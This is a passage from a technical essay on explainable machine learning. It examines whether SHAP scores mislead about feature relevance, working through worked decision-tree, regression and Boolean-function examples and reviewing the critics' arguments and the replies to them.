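The adversarial examples that change the fewest features therefore involve only relevant features, but they may not include all of them. Take the paper classifier from the circuit section, fg AND (dtr OR (nf AND na)), and a paper with all four properties. The classifier would reject the paper if it broke the guidelines (fg), and no other single change would lead to rejection. The other three features are still relevant, because the classifier would also reject the paper if it lost the deep result (dtr) together with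 either the new framework (nf) or the nice applications (na).

Huang and Marques-Silva present this link as further support for their standard. However, a minimal adversarial example in this sense just changes the features in a contrastive explanation. The two therefore always match, and their agreement is not independent evidence that SHAP scores are wrong. It does show that relevance captures which features an attacker would need to change, something researchers already cared about.

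### The critics' definition

Létoffé and colleagues say that SHAP scores comply with relevance if a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. They call scores *misleading* if they do not comply, either because an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score or because a relevant feature has a score of zero.

The accepted paper from the circuit section follows the guidelines and has a new framework and nice applications, but no deep theoretical result. Its only abductive explanation is {fg, nf, na}. If we leave out fg, the paper might break the guidelines and be rejected. If we leave out nf or na, the paper might lack that property and have no deep result to make up for it, so the classifier could reject it. The contrastive explanations are {fg}, {nf} and {na}. Since dtr occurs in none of these sets, it is irrelevant, yet its exact score is −9/64, which is misleading by the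 critics' definition.

The definition has no threshold, so it doesn't distinguish −9/64 from a score a thousand times smaller. In this example, ranking the features by the size of their scores still puts dtr last, below all the relevant features. The critics also describe worse cases, in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives three reasons for regarding irrelevant features as unimportant, and so for expecting them to score zero. First, Occam's razor favours explanations with nothing superfluous. Second, if superfluous features were allowed, the set of all features would explain every prediction. Third, an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, provided that the features in an abductive explanation keep their values.

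The first two are good reasons to keep explanations short, but they do not determine how to score the features left out. The third comes closer, but a relevant feature can have the same freedom. For the paper with all four properties, {fg, dtr} is an abductive explanation, so nf can take any value while those two features stay fixed. Yet nf is relevant because {fg, nf, na} is another abductive explanation. An irrelevant feature, by contrast, appears in no abductive explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that any sufficient set with an irrelevant feature therefore contains an abductive explanation without it.

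### Irrelevant features and dummy features

A dummy feature adds nothing to the value of any coalition. An irrelevant feature only has to be unnecessary for guaranteeing the prediction, which is a weaker condition. All features here are independent fair bits. The table shows how learning that the accepted paper has no deep result changes its chance of acceptance, depending on what else we know.

| Features already known | Chance of acceptance | Chance after learning dtr = 0 | Change |
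|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/16 | 1/8 | −3/16 |
| fg | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| nf | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| na | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| fg, nf | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| fg, na | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| nf, na | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| fg, nf, na | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Acceptance is certain only in the last row, both before and after we learn dtr, so this feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. But it lowers the chance of acceptance in six of the eight rows, so it is not a dummy, and its non-zero score doesn't violate any Shapley axiom. The changes, multiplied by their Shapley weights, add up to −9/64. This score reflects the fact that, in this model, learning that a paper lacks a deep result makes acceptance less likely until we know that the paper has both a new framework and nice applications.

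For Boolean classifiers, every dummy feature is irrelevant if all inputs have nonzero probability. A relevant feature completes at least one sufficient set. Adding it to the rest of that set changes the coalition's value to the prediction, so the feature contributes something and is not a dummy. The accepted paper shows that the converse is false, since an irrelevant feature need not be a dummy.

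Interventional SHAP, unlike conditional SHAP, gives zero to any feature that the model ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this property *uninformativeness*. The property does not apply to dtr, because the model uses dtr to decide the outcome for papers that follow the guidelines but have no new framework.

A feature is irrelevant at every instance exactly when the model ignores it. If changing the feature alone alters the output for even one input, the feature is a contrastive explanation for that input and so is relevant there. Interventional SHAP therefore matches the critics' standard on features that the model never uses, and differs from it on features that the model uses for some inputs but does not need for the one being explained.

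Marques-Silva and Huang object that predictions for inputs "essentially unrelated with the given instance" can change the order of the scores. In the table, every negative change does come from considering papers that, unlike the accepted one, lack a new framework or nice applications. This influence is built into SHAP scores, because they explain how a prediction differs from the average over all inputs.

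Shapley values also depend on what variables add to incomplete coalitions, which causes trouble in feature selection, where the aim is to find variables that a model can do without. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. $X_1$ and every noise term have variance 1. Once we know $X_3$, the other two variables add nothing. But if a coalition's value is the outcome variance it explains, the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. These values correctly average what each variable adds across the different orders, but they do not show that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are redundant.

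### Weaknesses of relevance as a standard

Relevance works well as a standard in some cases. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, $x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$ at (1,1), each feature is an abductive explanation by itself, so both are relevant, which agrees with their positive SHAP scores.

The critics' definition is harder to defend for linear models. Suppose a linear model predicts how much an applicant can borrow, and the applicant's income is exactly average. The SHAP score of income is then zero. Létoffé and colleagues extend relevance to numerical outputs by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is small, income is relevant because a different income would change the output by more than the tolerance, so their definition counts the zero as misleading. But the zero is accurate as a comparison with the average, because this income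 moved the prediction neither up nor down.

Relevance also has no degrees, and Marques-Silva and Huang themselves call it "coarse-grained". In the classifier $\varphi \text{ OR } y$ from the section on hardness, $\varphi$ has 20 features and rejects a single input, which differs from the instance in every feature. Changing the prediction requires changing all 21 features, so a single input out of about two million makes all of them relevant. The SHAP score of $y$, about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, gives a better idea of how rarely $y$ matters.

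Another difficulty is that sufficiency covers all possible inputs, including ones that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Létoffé and colleagues also use a version that checks only the rows of a sample, but this makes relevance depend on the choice of data, as SHAP scores do. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with seven rows, in which the instance (1,1,1,1) has the contrastive explanations $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_4\}$. But all seven rows also fit a classifier that outputs the value of $x_1$. So $x_2$ and $x_4$ can be relevant relative to a sample even when the model ignores them, as also happens with conditional SHAP.

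### Different questions

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva respond to comments on their earlier reports without naming the commentators. One objection is that SHAP scores and relevance may be unrelated measures of importance. For example, the accepted paper's author might want to know which properties secured its acceptance. The abductive explanation lists them: following the guidelines, the new framework and the nice applications. The author might also ask whether the lack of a deep result was a disadvantage. The SHAP score gives a sensible answer to that question too, which is that it was a disadvantage on average over the orders in which we could learn the paper's properties.

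*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) provides independent support for this view. It compares several definitions of an irrelevant feature. For example, a feature may be statistically independent of the outcome, add no information once the others are known, or have no causal effect. These definitions can conflict. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair bits differ, each bit alone is independent of the outcome, but it determines the outcome once we know the other bit. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that no definition is universally correct, and that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if both are known to target the same definition. By that rule, a mismatch with relevance counts against SHAP scores only if they are supposed to measure relevance.

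The critics reply that users read a SHAP score as the feature's importance for this prediction, and a zero as no importance. Huang and Marques-Silva point to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero, and promised that the contributions would reflect "any effect the features might have" on the classifier's output.

Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that neither "influence" nor "effect" had a formal definition, and argue that the claims fail on the usual meanings of these words. Whether the first claim fails depends on how we read it. The lack of a deep result doesn't influence the decision once we know the rest of the paper, but it does before then. The second claim is false even by SHAP's own standards, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

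Some examples make the critics' reading seem natural. Marques-Silva uses a classifier that outputs 1 if any of four features is 1, with the instance (0,0,0,1). This is like an alarm with four sensors, of which only the fourth is on. Most people would say that the alarm is sounding because of the fourth sensor and that the other three have nothing to do with it. Under the uniform distribution, the fourth sensor scores 15/64 and each of the others scores −11/192. The negative scores are accurate in the same way as the score of dtr, since each sensor that is off makes an alarm less likely while the fourth is unknown. But they don't much help someone who wants to know why the alarm is sounding.

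How people read SHAP scores is an empirical question, but *Explainability is Not a Game* answers it with example classifiers and the meaning that SHAP's proponents give to the scores, not with experiments on users. Before those examples were published, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations.

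Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, defends its use on practical grounds. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar objects to "explainability perfectionism" and argues that showing how a method can mislead in one scenario does not show that it does more harm than good overall. Molnar considers it infeasible to measure the overall benefit, because that would take a representative sample of real applications. Molnar also shows that SHAP scores reproduce the slopes of linear models and the curves of additive ones, as evidence that the scores are connected to what a model does. But features do not interact in those models, so a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. The lack of a deep result got its negative score because its effect depends on other features. Molnar agrees that such interactions make the scores harder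 to interpret.

Other defenders point to SHAP's record. One study, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, justifies using SHAP because it has contributed to discoveries in leading journals and because Lundberg and Lee's paper has more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on the SHAP library. The citation count is no evidence that the scores are right, but whether a particular conclusion needs reassessing depends on how the researchers used the scores. Those who took a non-zero score as proof that a feature was needed for a prediction were mistaken, but those who used the scores to compare predictions with an average may not have been.

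Both sides accept the mathematics. Marques-Silva says that the theory of Shapley values is correct and that the fault lies in the value function, which the axioms do not specify. The "different questions" defence works well for the example of the accepted paper, where the negative score of dtr has a clear meaning. Huang and Marques-Silva reply with more extreme cases, in which a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself scores zero, while features that play no part in guaranteeing it get nonzero scores. They write that they cannot see any meaning for such scores that would not mislead a decision-maker.

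## Can the feature that decides a prediction score zero?

*Explainability is Not a Game* presents a small decision tree in which one feature determines the prediction by itself but has an exact SHAP score of zero. The two other features have nonzero scores, although they make no difference to this prediction.

### The college example

A hypothetical college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up, from 0 to 7. Feature $x_1$ is 1 for honours students, and $x_2$ is 1 for students from urban households. Feature $x_3$ encodes the field of study as 0 for humanities, 1 for arts and 2 for sciences. All 12 combinations are equally likely.

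The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. Its predictions for the others are as follows.

| Students with $x_1 = 0$ | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-urban household | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Urban household | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The instance is (1,1,2), an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, and the prediction is 1. The prediction stays 1 for any household and field as long as $x_1 = 1$, and it is never 1 when $x_1 = 0$. The set $\{x_1\}$ is therefore the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, so $x_1$ is relevant and the other two features are irrelevant.

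The table gives the average prediction for each coalition.

| Features in the coalition | Inputs that agree | Sum of predictions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 17 | 17/12 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 10 | 5/3 |
| $x_3$ | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues work through the same example, but one of their tables gives the value for $x_2$ as 10/12 instead of 10/6. This is a misprint, since the next step of their calculation uses 5/3.

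### How the contributions cancel

Whenever $x_1$ joins a coalition, the value becomes 1, falling if it was above 1 and rising if it was below.

| Features already in the coalition | Change when $x_1$ joins | Shapley weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| $x_2$ | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| $x_3$ | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

The products add up to zero. The household feature $x_2$ changes the value only if it joins first, when it raises the average from 17/12 to 5/3. Its score is therefore 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12. The field of study lowers the value by 11/12 if it joins first and by 7/6 if it joins after $x_2$ alone, so its score is

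$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13\left(-\tfrac{11}{12}\right) + \tfrac16\left(-\tfrac76\right) = -\tfrac12.$$

The three scores, 0, 1/12 and −1/2, add up to 1 − 17/12 = −5/12, as the efficiency axiom requires.

Students outside the honours programme take up 11/6 activities on average, and those from urban households take up 7/3. Both averages are above 1, so learning that our student is in the programme lowers the expected number if we know nothing else or only the household. But the tree predicts no activities for science students outside the programme, so learning the same thing raises the expected number if we already know the field. Over all the orders in which we could learn the features, the decreases and increases cancel exactly.

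The zero is therefore a correct average, but $x_1$ is not a dummy feature, since it changes the value of every coalition it joins. If we averaged the absolute values of the changes instead, $x_1$ would get 1/2, the same as the field of study, and the household would get 1/12. But these numbers would no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

### Other trees with the same pattern

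*Explainability is Not a Game* derives the example from a more general tree. Let $c$ be the output when $x_1 = 1$, and let $a_{jk}$ be the output when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = j$ and $x_3 = k$. None of the six outputs $a_{jk}$ may equal $c$, so that $x_1$ alone still decides whether the output is $c$. The instance is again (1,1,2). We can write the article's formula for the score of $x_1$ as

$$\phi_1 = \frac12\left[c - \frac{2a_{00} + 2a_{01} + 5a_{02} + 4a_{10} + 4a_{11} + 19a_{12}}{36}\right].$$

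The six coefficients add up to 36, so the fraction is a weighted average of the outputs on the other branch. The score is zero exactly when this average equals the prediction. The output $a_{12}$ has by far the largest weight because it belongs to the input (0,1,2), which differs from the instance only in $x_1$ and therefore counts towards the value of every coalition without $x_1$.

The factor 1/2 is the probability that $x_1 = 0$. If the college had more honours students and nothing else changed, this factor would shrink but the bracket would stay the same. The zero in the example therefore does not depend on how many students are in the programme.

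The other two scores are

$$\phi_2 = \frac{-2a_{00} - 2a_{01} - 5a_{02} + 2a_{10} + 2a_{11} + 5a_{12}}{72},$$

$$\phi_3 = \frac{-a_{00} - a_{01} + 2a_{02} - 2a_{10} - 2a_{11} + 4a_{12}}{36}.$$

Neither formula contains $c$, so an honours student's scores for household and field depend only on predictions for students outside the programme.

We can use these formulas to construct more examples. We choose six outputs for which $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ are not zero, and set $c$ to their weighted average. If $c$ differs from all six outputs, the tree has the same pattern as the original. There are infinitely many such trees, since multiplying every output by the same nonzero number multiplies the scores by that number, and the zero score stays zero.

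The classes in the college example are whole numbers from 0 to 7. If we keep $c = 1$ and the four zeros in the table of predictions, the score of $x_1$ is zero only if $a_{01} + 2a_{11} = 18$. This equation has two solutions in that range: $a_{01} = 4$ and $a_{11} = 7$, as in the original tree, or $a_{01} = a_{11} = 6$. In the second case, household has no effect on any prediction, so its score is zero too.

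The recipe also works when two features decide the prediction together. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a four-feature tree in which the first two features are both necessary and together sufficient to guarantee the prediction. They chose the outputs elsewhere in the tree so that both features score zero. The other two features, which are irrelevant, score about −0.04 and −0.21.

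### The second tree

For comparison, *Explainability is Not a Game* includes a second tree that differs from the first only in its predictions for arts students outside the honours programme. The second tree predicts 2 activities instead of 4 for those from non-urban households, and 3 instead of 7 for those from urban ones. The instance, its prediction and the logical explanations are the same for both trees.

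| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 17/12 | 11/12 |
| Score of $x_1$ (honours) | 0 | 5/18 |
| Score of $x_2$ (household) | 1/12 | 1/36 |
| Score of $x_3$ (field) | −1/2 | −2/9 |
| Order by size of score | $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_1$ | $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$ |

In the second tree, the feature that decides the prediction ranks first, although the irrelevant features still have non-zero scores. The article calls the reason for the change in ranking "inscrutable", but the change follows from the formula for $\phi_1$. The weighted average on the other branch is 1 in the first tree and 4/9 in the second, so being an honours student now raises the predicted number overall. The explanation is still awkward for someone who wants to know why this science student got a prediction of 1, because it depends on arts students.

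A score of exactly zero requires the outputs to balance exactly, which would be a coincidence in a model trained on real data. A wrong ranking does not require such precision. Suppose we keep the first tree's prediction of 4 for non-urban arts students and change only the 7 for urban ones to some other number $s$. The scores of honours status and field become

$$\phi_1 = \frac{7-s}{18}, \qquad \phi_3 = -\frac{2+s}{18}.$$

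Field of study has the larger absolute score whenever $s$ is greater than 2.5. With $s = 5$, for example, the decisive feature now scores 1/9 instead of zero, but field of study, which is irrelevant, scores −7/18, 3.5 times as large in absolute value.

### Class labels as quantities

The main objection to the example is that it treats class labels as quantities. Many classifiers choose between categories such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". If we number these 0, 4 and 7, the average of the labels for cat and horse is 3.5, which means nothing. The numbers are arbitrary, so scores that depend on them are arbitrary too.

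If the class numbers are only names, the second tree is the first with class 4 renamed 2 and class 7 renamed 3. The two trees are then the same classifier, and a sensible explanation should not change with the names. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) calls this requirement *value independence*. SHAP scores based on the average class number do not meet it.

A user who wants to know why the tree chose class 1 can recode the output as 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class. Both trees then output $x_1$. A coalition has value 1 if it contains $x_1$ and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the decisive feature, $x_1$, scores 1/2 and the two irrelevant features score 0.

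This result holds beyond the two trees. Suppose a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the prediction is 1, and one feature guarantees it. When this feature joins a coalition, the value rises to 1 or stays there, because an average of zeros and ones cannot exceed 1. The feature's contributions are therefore never negative and cannot cancel out. If all inputs have nonzero probability and the classifier does not always output 1, adding the feature to the empty coalition raises the value, so its score is positive. For a prediction of 0, the signs are reversed and the score is negative. A Boolean classifier therefore never gives a score of zero to a feature that decides the prediction alone. It can still give zero to a relevant feature that needs others to guarantee the prediction, and non-zero scores to irrelevant features, as the next section discusses.

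Létoffé and colleagues tested the recoding on six small decision trees with more than two classes, which earlier papers had used as counterexamples. They ran the SHAP library on every possible input and checked whether any irrelevant feature had a larger absolute estimated score than a relevant one. This happened for 43 of the 112 inputs with the original class numbers and for none with the recoded outputs. The result suggests that the class numbers caused much of the problem in these examples, but the trees are too few and too deliberately chosen to represent classifiers in general.

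Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that treating classes as ordered numbers can seem artificial. They argue that the expected value is "ill-defined" for categorical classes and count this as a flaw in SHAP scores. The problem is a good reason not to average class labels, but users can explain class probabilities instead, as the SHAP library does for random forests. If every leaf of a decision tree assigns one class with certainty, explaining the probability of class 1 is the same as recoding the output as 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class.

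The objection only partly applies to the college scenario, because its classes are numbers of activities. Seven activities are more than four, and the average number is meaningful. The recoded scores explain why the prediction is exactly one activity, whereas the original scores explain why it is lower than the average of 17/12. A college that wants the second explanation would lose information by recoding, because the recoded output treats 0 and 7 activities as equally different from 1.

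### A regression tree with two features

To answer the objection, Létoffé and colleagues constructed a regression tree, whose outputs are already quantities. They took the tree's structure from a statistics textbook and changed the predicted values. The tree has two binary features, and all four inputs are equally likely. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −1/2 for $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 for $x_2 = 1$. The instance to be explained is (1,1).

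| Features in the coalition | Outputs averaged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = \tfrac18 - \tfrac18 = 0,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The prediction is 1/4 above the average, and SHAP assigns the whole difference to $x_2$. But when $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. Someone who wanted a different output and followed the scores would change $x_2$, which would leave the output at 1. Changing $x_1$ instead would raise it to 3/2.

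We could recode this output as "exactly 1 or not", which would again give the whole score to $x_1$. But for a model that predicts a price or a dose, this would treat a tiny difference from the prediction the same as a huge one, and users of regression models usually care about the size of the difference.

The zero doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Marques-Silva and colleagues generalise the tree by replacing −1/2 with $1 - 6d$ and 3/2 with $1 + 2d$, where $d$ is any nonzero number. The original tree has $d = 1/4$. The values of the four coalitions, in the order of the table, are then $1 - d$, 1, $1 + d$ and 1, so $x_1$ scores zero and $x_2$ scores $d$. By choosing $d$, we can give the irrelevant feature $x_2$ any nonzero score without changing the output at $x_1 = 1$.

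Whether $x_2$ is irrelevant depends on how far two outputs can differ and still count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues set this tolerance at 0.5, which must be a slip, because an output of 3/2 would then count as the same as 1. Fixing $x_2 = 1$ would therefore also guarantee the prediction, and both features would be relevant. The example works as intended with any tolerance below 0.5, or if the outputs have to be exactly equal, as in the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues. Even with a tolerance of 0.5, $x_1$ would be relevant and have a score of zero.

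The cancellation can also occur without averaging over inputs. For baseline SHAP, Létoffé and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. With the reference input (0,0) and the instance (1,1), the coalition values are 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for $x_1$ alone, 2 for $x_2$ alone and 1 for both. Feature $x_1$ raises the value by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins second, so its score is again zero, while $x_2$ scores 1.

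In all these examples, the prediction lies between other possible outputs, so fixing the decisive feature can raise or lower the expected output. This can also happen in a classifier that outputs probabilities. If we add 1/2 to every output of the regression tree and divide by 2, we get a model that assigns a probability of 0.75 when $x_1 = 1$, and 0 or 1, depending on $x_2$, when $x_1 = 0$. The scores at (1,1) are then 0 for $x_1$ and 1/8 for $x_2$. Explaining class probabilities instead of class labels therefore rules out a zero for the decisive feature when the predicted probability is 0 or 1, but not when it is in between.

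## How common are misleading scores?

Marques-Silva and Huang constructed the trees in the previous section to have misleading scores, so the trees prove that such scores can occur but not how often they do. The critics have looked for misleading scores among all small Boolean functions and in classifiers learned from data, and have also proved that such scores exist for larger functions and for continuous models.

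### All functions of four features

A binary classifier with four binary features is a table of 16 outputs, so there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 such classifiers. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva explained the prediction of every classifier on each of its 16 inputs, for a total of 1,048,576 instances. They treated all inputs as equally likely, so the value of a coalition is the average output over the rows that match the instance on the coalition's features. To find the relevant features, they determined which sets of features guarantee the prediction, then checked for each feature whether adding it ever turns a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does.

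They defined four ways scores can conflict with relevance, numbered I1 to I4. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) lists six. The table gives the share of four-feature functions that have each issue for at least one instance. The figures for I5 and I6 come from the preliminary version of *Explainability is Not a Game*.

| Issue | Definition | Share of functions |
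|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| I3 | A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| I4 | I1 and I3 occur for the same instance | 3.96% |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% |
| I6 | An irrelevant and a relevant feature have non-zero scores of the same sign | 55.03% |

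A function counts toward these percentages if even one of its 16 instances is faulty, so they greatly overstate the risk for a single prediction. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 instances (10%). A relevant feature scores zero in at most 4.1% of instances, and I4 occurs in at most 0.55%.

I1 is so common because it follows almost directly from the definitions. The search covers about 4.2 million scores, four for each instance. Based on the definition of relevance, 816,512 of these scores belong to irrelevant features. Huang and Marques-Silva found that 781,696 of those, about 96%, are not zero. This mostly confirms that SHAP scores and relevance measure different things. Reversed rankings are a better guide to practical harm, because many users look only at the top few features.

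### An irrelevant feature in first place

The search also found more than 1,500 instances in which every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one. One of the functions involved, with some of the 0s and 1s swapped, describes a warning lamp on a machine with a main switch and three sensors. The lamp lights if the switch is on and exactly one sensor has failed. In the instance, the switch is on, all three sensors work, and the lamp is off.

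The lamp is off whenever the sensors work, whether or not the switch is on. The working sensors form the only abductive explanation, so the switch is irrelevant. The table shows how learning that the switch is on changes the chance of a warning.

| Sensors known to work | Chance of a warning | Chance once the switch is known to be on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
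| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the features join in a random order, the switch is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors. Its score is therefore the average of the four changes, which is 11/64, or about 0.172. Each sensor scores −23/192, or about −0.120, so the irrelevant switch ranks first by absolute score.

The signed scores are less misleading than the ranking. The switch has a positive score because it makes a warning more likely, and the sensors have negative scores because they make one less likely. Someone who looks only at the negative scores to learn what kept the lamp off finds exactly the three sensors. Signs do not help in this way when an irrelevant feature's score has the same sign as a relevant one's (issue I6).

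### More than four features

Five binary features already allow $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, functions. Huang and Marques-Silva report similar observations for larger functions, but they could examine only a fraction of these. The issues might therefore have been peculiar to very small functions, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* points out. That paper proved that they also occur in larger functions. Létoffé and colleagues give the following minimum numbers of features.

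| Issue | Létoffé and colleagues construct an example for |
|---|---|
| I1 | every $n \ge 3$ |
| I3 | every odd $n \ge 3$ |
| I4 | every even $n \ge 4$ |
| I5 | every $n \ge 4$ |
| I6 | every $n \ge 4$ |

I2 occurs whenever I4 or I5 does, so it needs no separate proof. I4 includes I3, so the two constructions together also produce a relevant feature with a score of zero for every $n \ge 3$.

For I3, the proof uses a feature that selects between two copies of the same function, each with its own features. The smallest case is the earlier classifier that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$, at the instance (1,1,1), where the selector $x_1$ is relevant. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if we know only that $x_2 = 1$, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if we know only that $x_3 = 1$. It changes nothing if we know neither or both. The two changes are equal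 and opposite and have the same weight, so $x_1$ scores zero. In larger examples, every coalition has a counterpart with the two copies swapped, and the selector's contributions to the two coalitions cancel. Two copies with $m$ features each plus a selector make $2m+1$ features, so this construction requires an odd number.

To get I1, Létoffé and colleagues start from a function that rejects the instance and add a feature $x_n$, which is 1 in the instance. When $x_n = 0$, the new function also accepts some extra inputs, chosen so that the smallest changes needed for acceptance stay the same. This keeps $x_n$ irrelevant. But fixing $x_n = 1$ excludes the extra inputs, so it can only lower the expected output, and the score of $x_n$ is negative. Adding a feature of this kind to the selector construction produces I4. For I6, they add one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Each feature makes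 the function accept extra inputs when it has its value in the instance, so both scores are positive.

The construction for I5 is the warning lamp with more sensors. With $m$ sensors, the switch scores

$$\frac{2^{m+1} - m - 2}{(m+1)\,2^{m+1}},$$

which is close to $1/(m+1)$ when $m$ is large. By the efficiency axiom, the sensors share what remains equally. With nine sensors, the switch scores about 0.099 and each sensor about −0.012, so the irrelevant feature's score is more than eight times as large as any relevant one's. With only two sensors, the switch scores 1/6 and each sensor −5/24, so the example first works with four features.

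Negating a classifier reverses the sign of every score but does not change which features are relevant. Each of the six issues is therefore as common among accepted instances as among rejected ones, counted across all Boolean functions.

These proofs give examples of every size, but they don't establish what share of functions have an issue. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* expresses "ample confidence" that the number of such functions is significant. But a large number can be a tiny share of the total, since 20 features allow $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions.

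We can get some idea of the trend by choosing a function at random. For feature $i$ to be irrelevant, changing it alone must leave the prediction the same, which has probability 1/2. For every other feature $j$, it must also not happen that changing both $i$ and $j$ alters the prediction while changing $j$ alone does not. This has probability 3/4 for each $j$. A feature is therefore irrelevant for a given instance with probability at most

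$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34\right)^{n-1}.$$

The bound is 21% for four features, close to the true figure of 19.5%, and falls to 0.2% for 20 features. In a typical large Boolean function, nearly every feature is relevant for nearly every instance, so there are few irrelevant features that could outrank relevant ones. But the number of instances per function doubles with each added feature, so the share of functions with at least one faulty instance can stay high even as the risk per prediction falls.

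Trained models are not random functions. In a decision tree like the college example, one feature can decide the prediction and make all the others irrelevant, however many there are. We therefore cannot infer from the rates for random functions whether misleading scores are more or less common in trained models.

### Continuous and differentiable models

The examples so far have finitely many possible inputs, and their output can jump when a feature changes. Many models used in practice take real numbers as inputs, and their output changes gradually. A function is *Lipschitz-continuous* if there is a constant $C$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $C \cdot d$. Researchers train models with a small $C$ to make them robust against adversarial examples, so one might hope that such models also have more sensible scores.

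Létoffé and colleagues first give a model with real-valued features whose output still jumps, then a Lipschitz-continuous one. The second has two features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and a parameter $\alpha$ that controls the size of the effect. For $\alpha = 1/2$, we can write their formula as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)\,s,$$

where the slope $s$ depends on the region:

| | $x_1 \le 1$ | $x_1 \ge 1$ |
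|---|---|---|
| $x_2 \le 1$ | 1 | 3 |
| $x_2 \ge 1$ | $14x_2 - 13$ | $5 - 2x_2$ |

The instance is (1,1), and the output is 1. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output for any $x_2$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The pieces of the function join continuously, and the output changes by at most 15 units per unit change in either feature.

If we know only that $x_2 = 1$, the output falls with slope 1 below $x_1 = 1$ and rises with slope 3 above it, so it averages 3/2. If $x_2$ is also unknown, it can be close to 2, where the output drops steeply for small $x_1$, which brings the overall average down to 1/2. The coalition values are as follows.

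| Features in the coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 3/2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |

The regression tree in the previous section has the same coalition values if $d = 1/2$, so the scores are again 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

For any other positive $\alpha$, the values match those of the tree with $d = \alpha$, so $x_2$ scores $\alpha$. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues sets $\alpha$ to 1/4 but lists the values for 1/2. The steepest slope in this family is $1 + 28\alpha$, so a strict cap on the slope would also cap the irrelevant feature's score. The Lipschitz condition alone sets no such cap, since it allows any constant $C$. It excludes very little here, because every continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces on a bounded range satisfies it.

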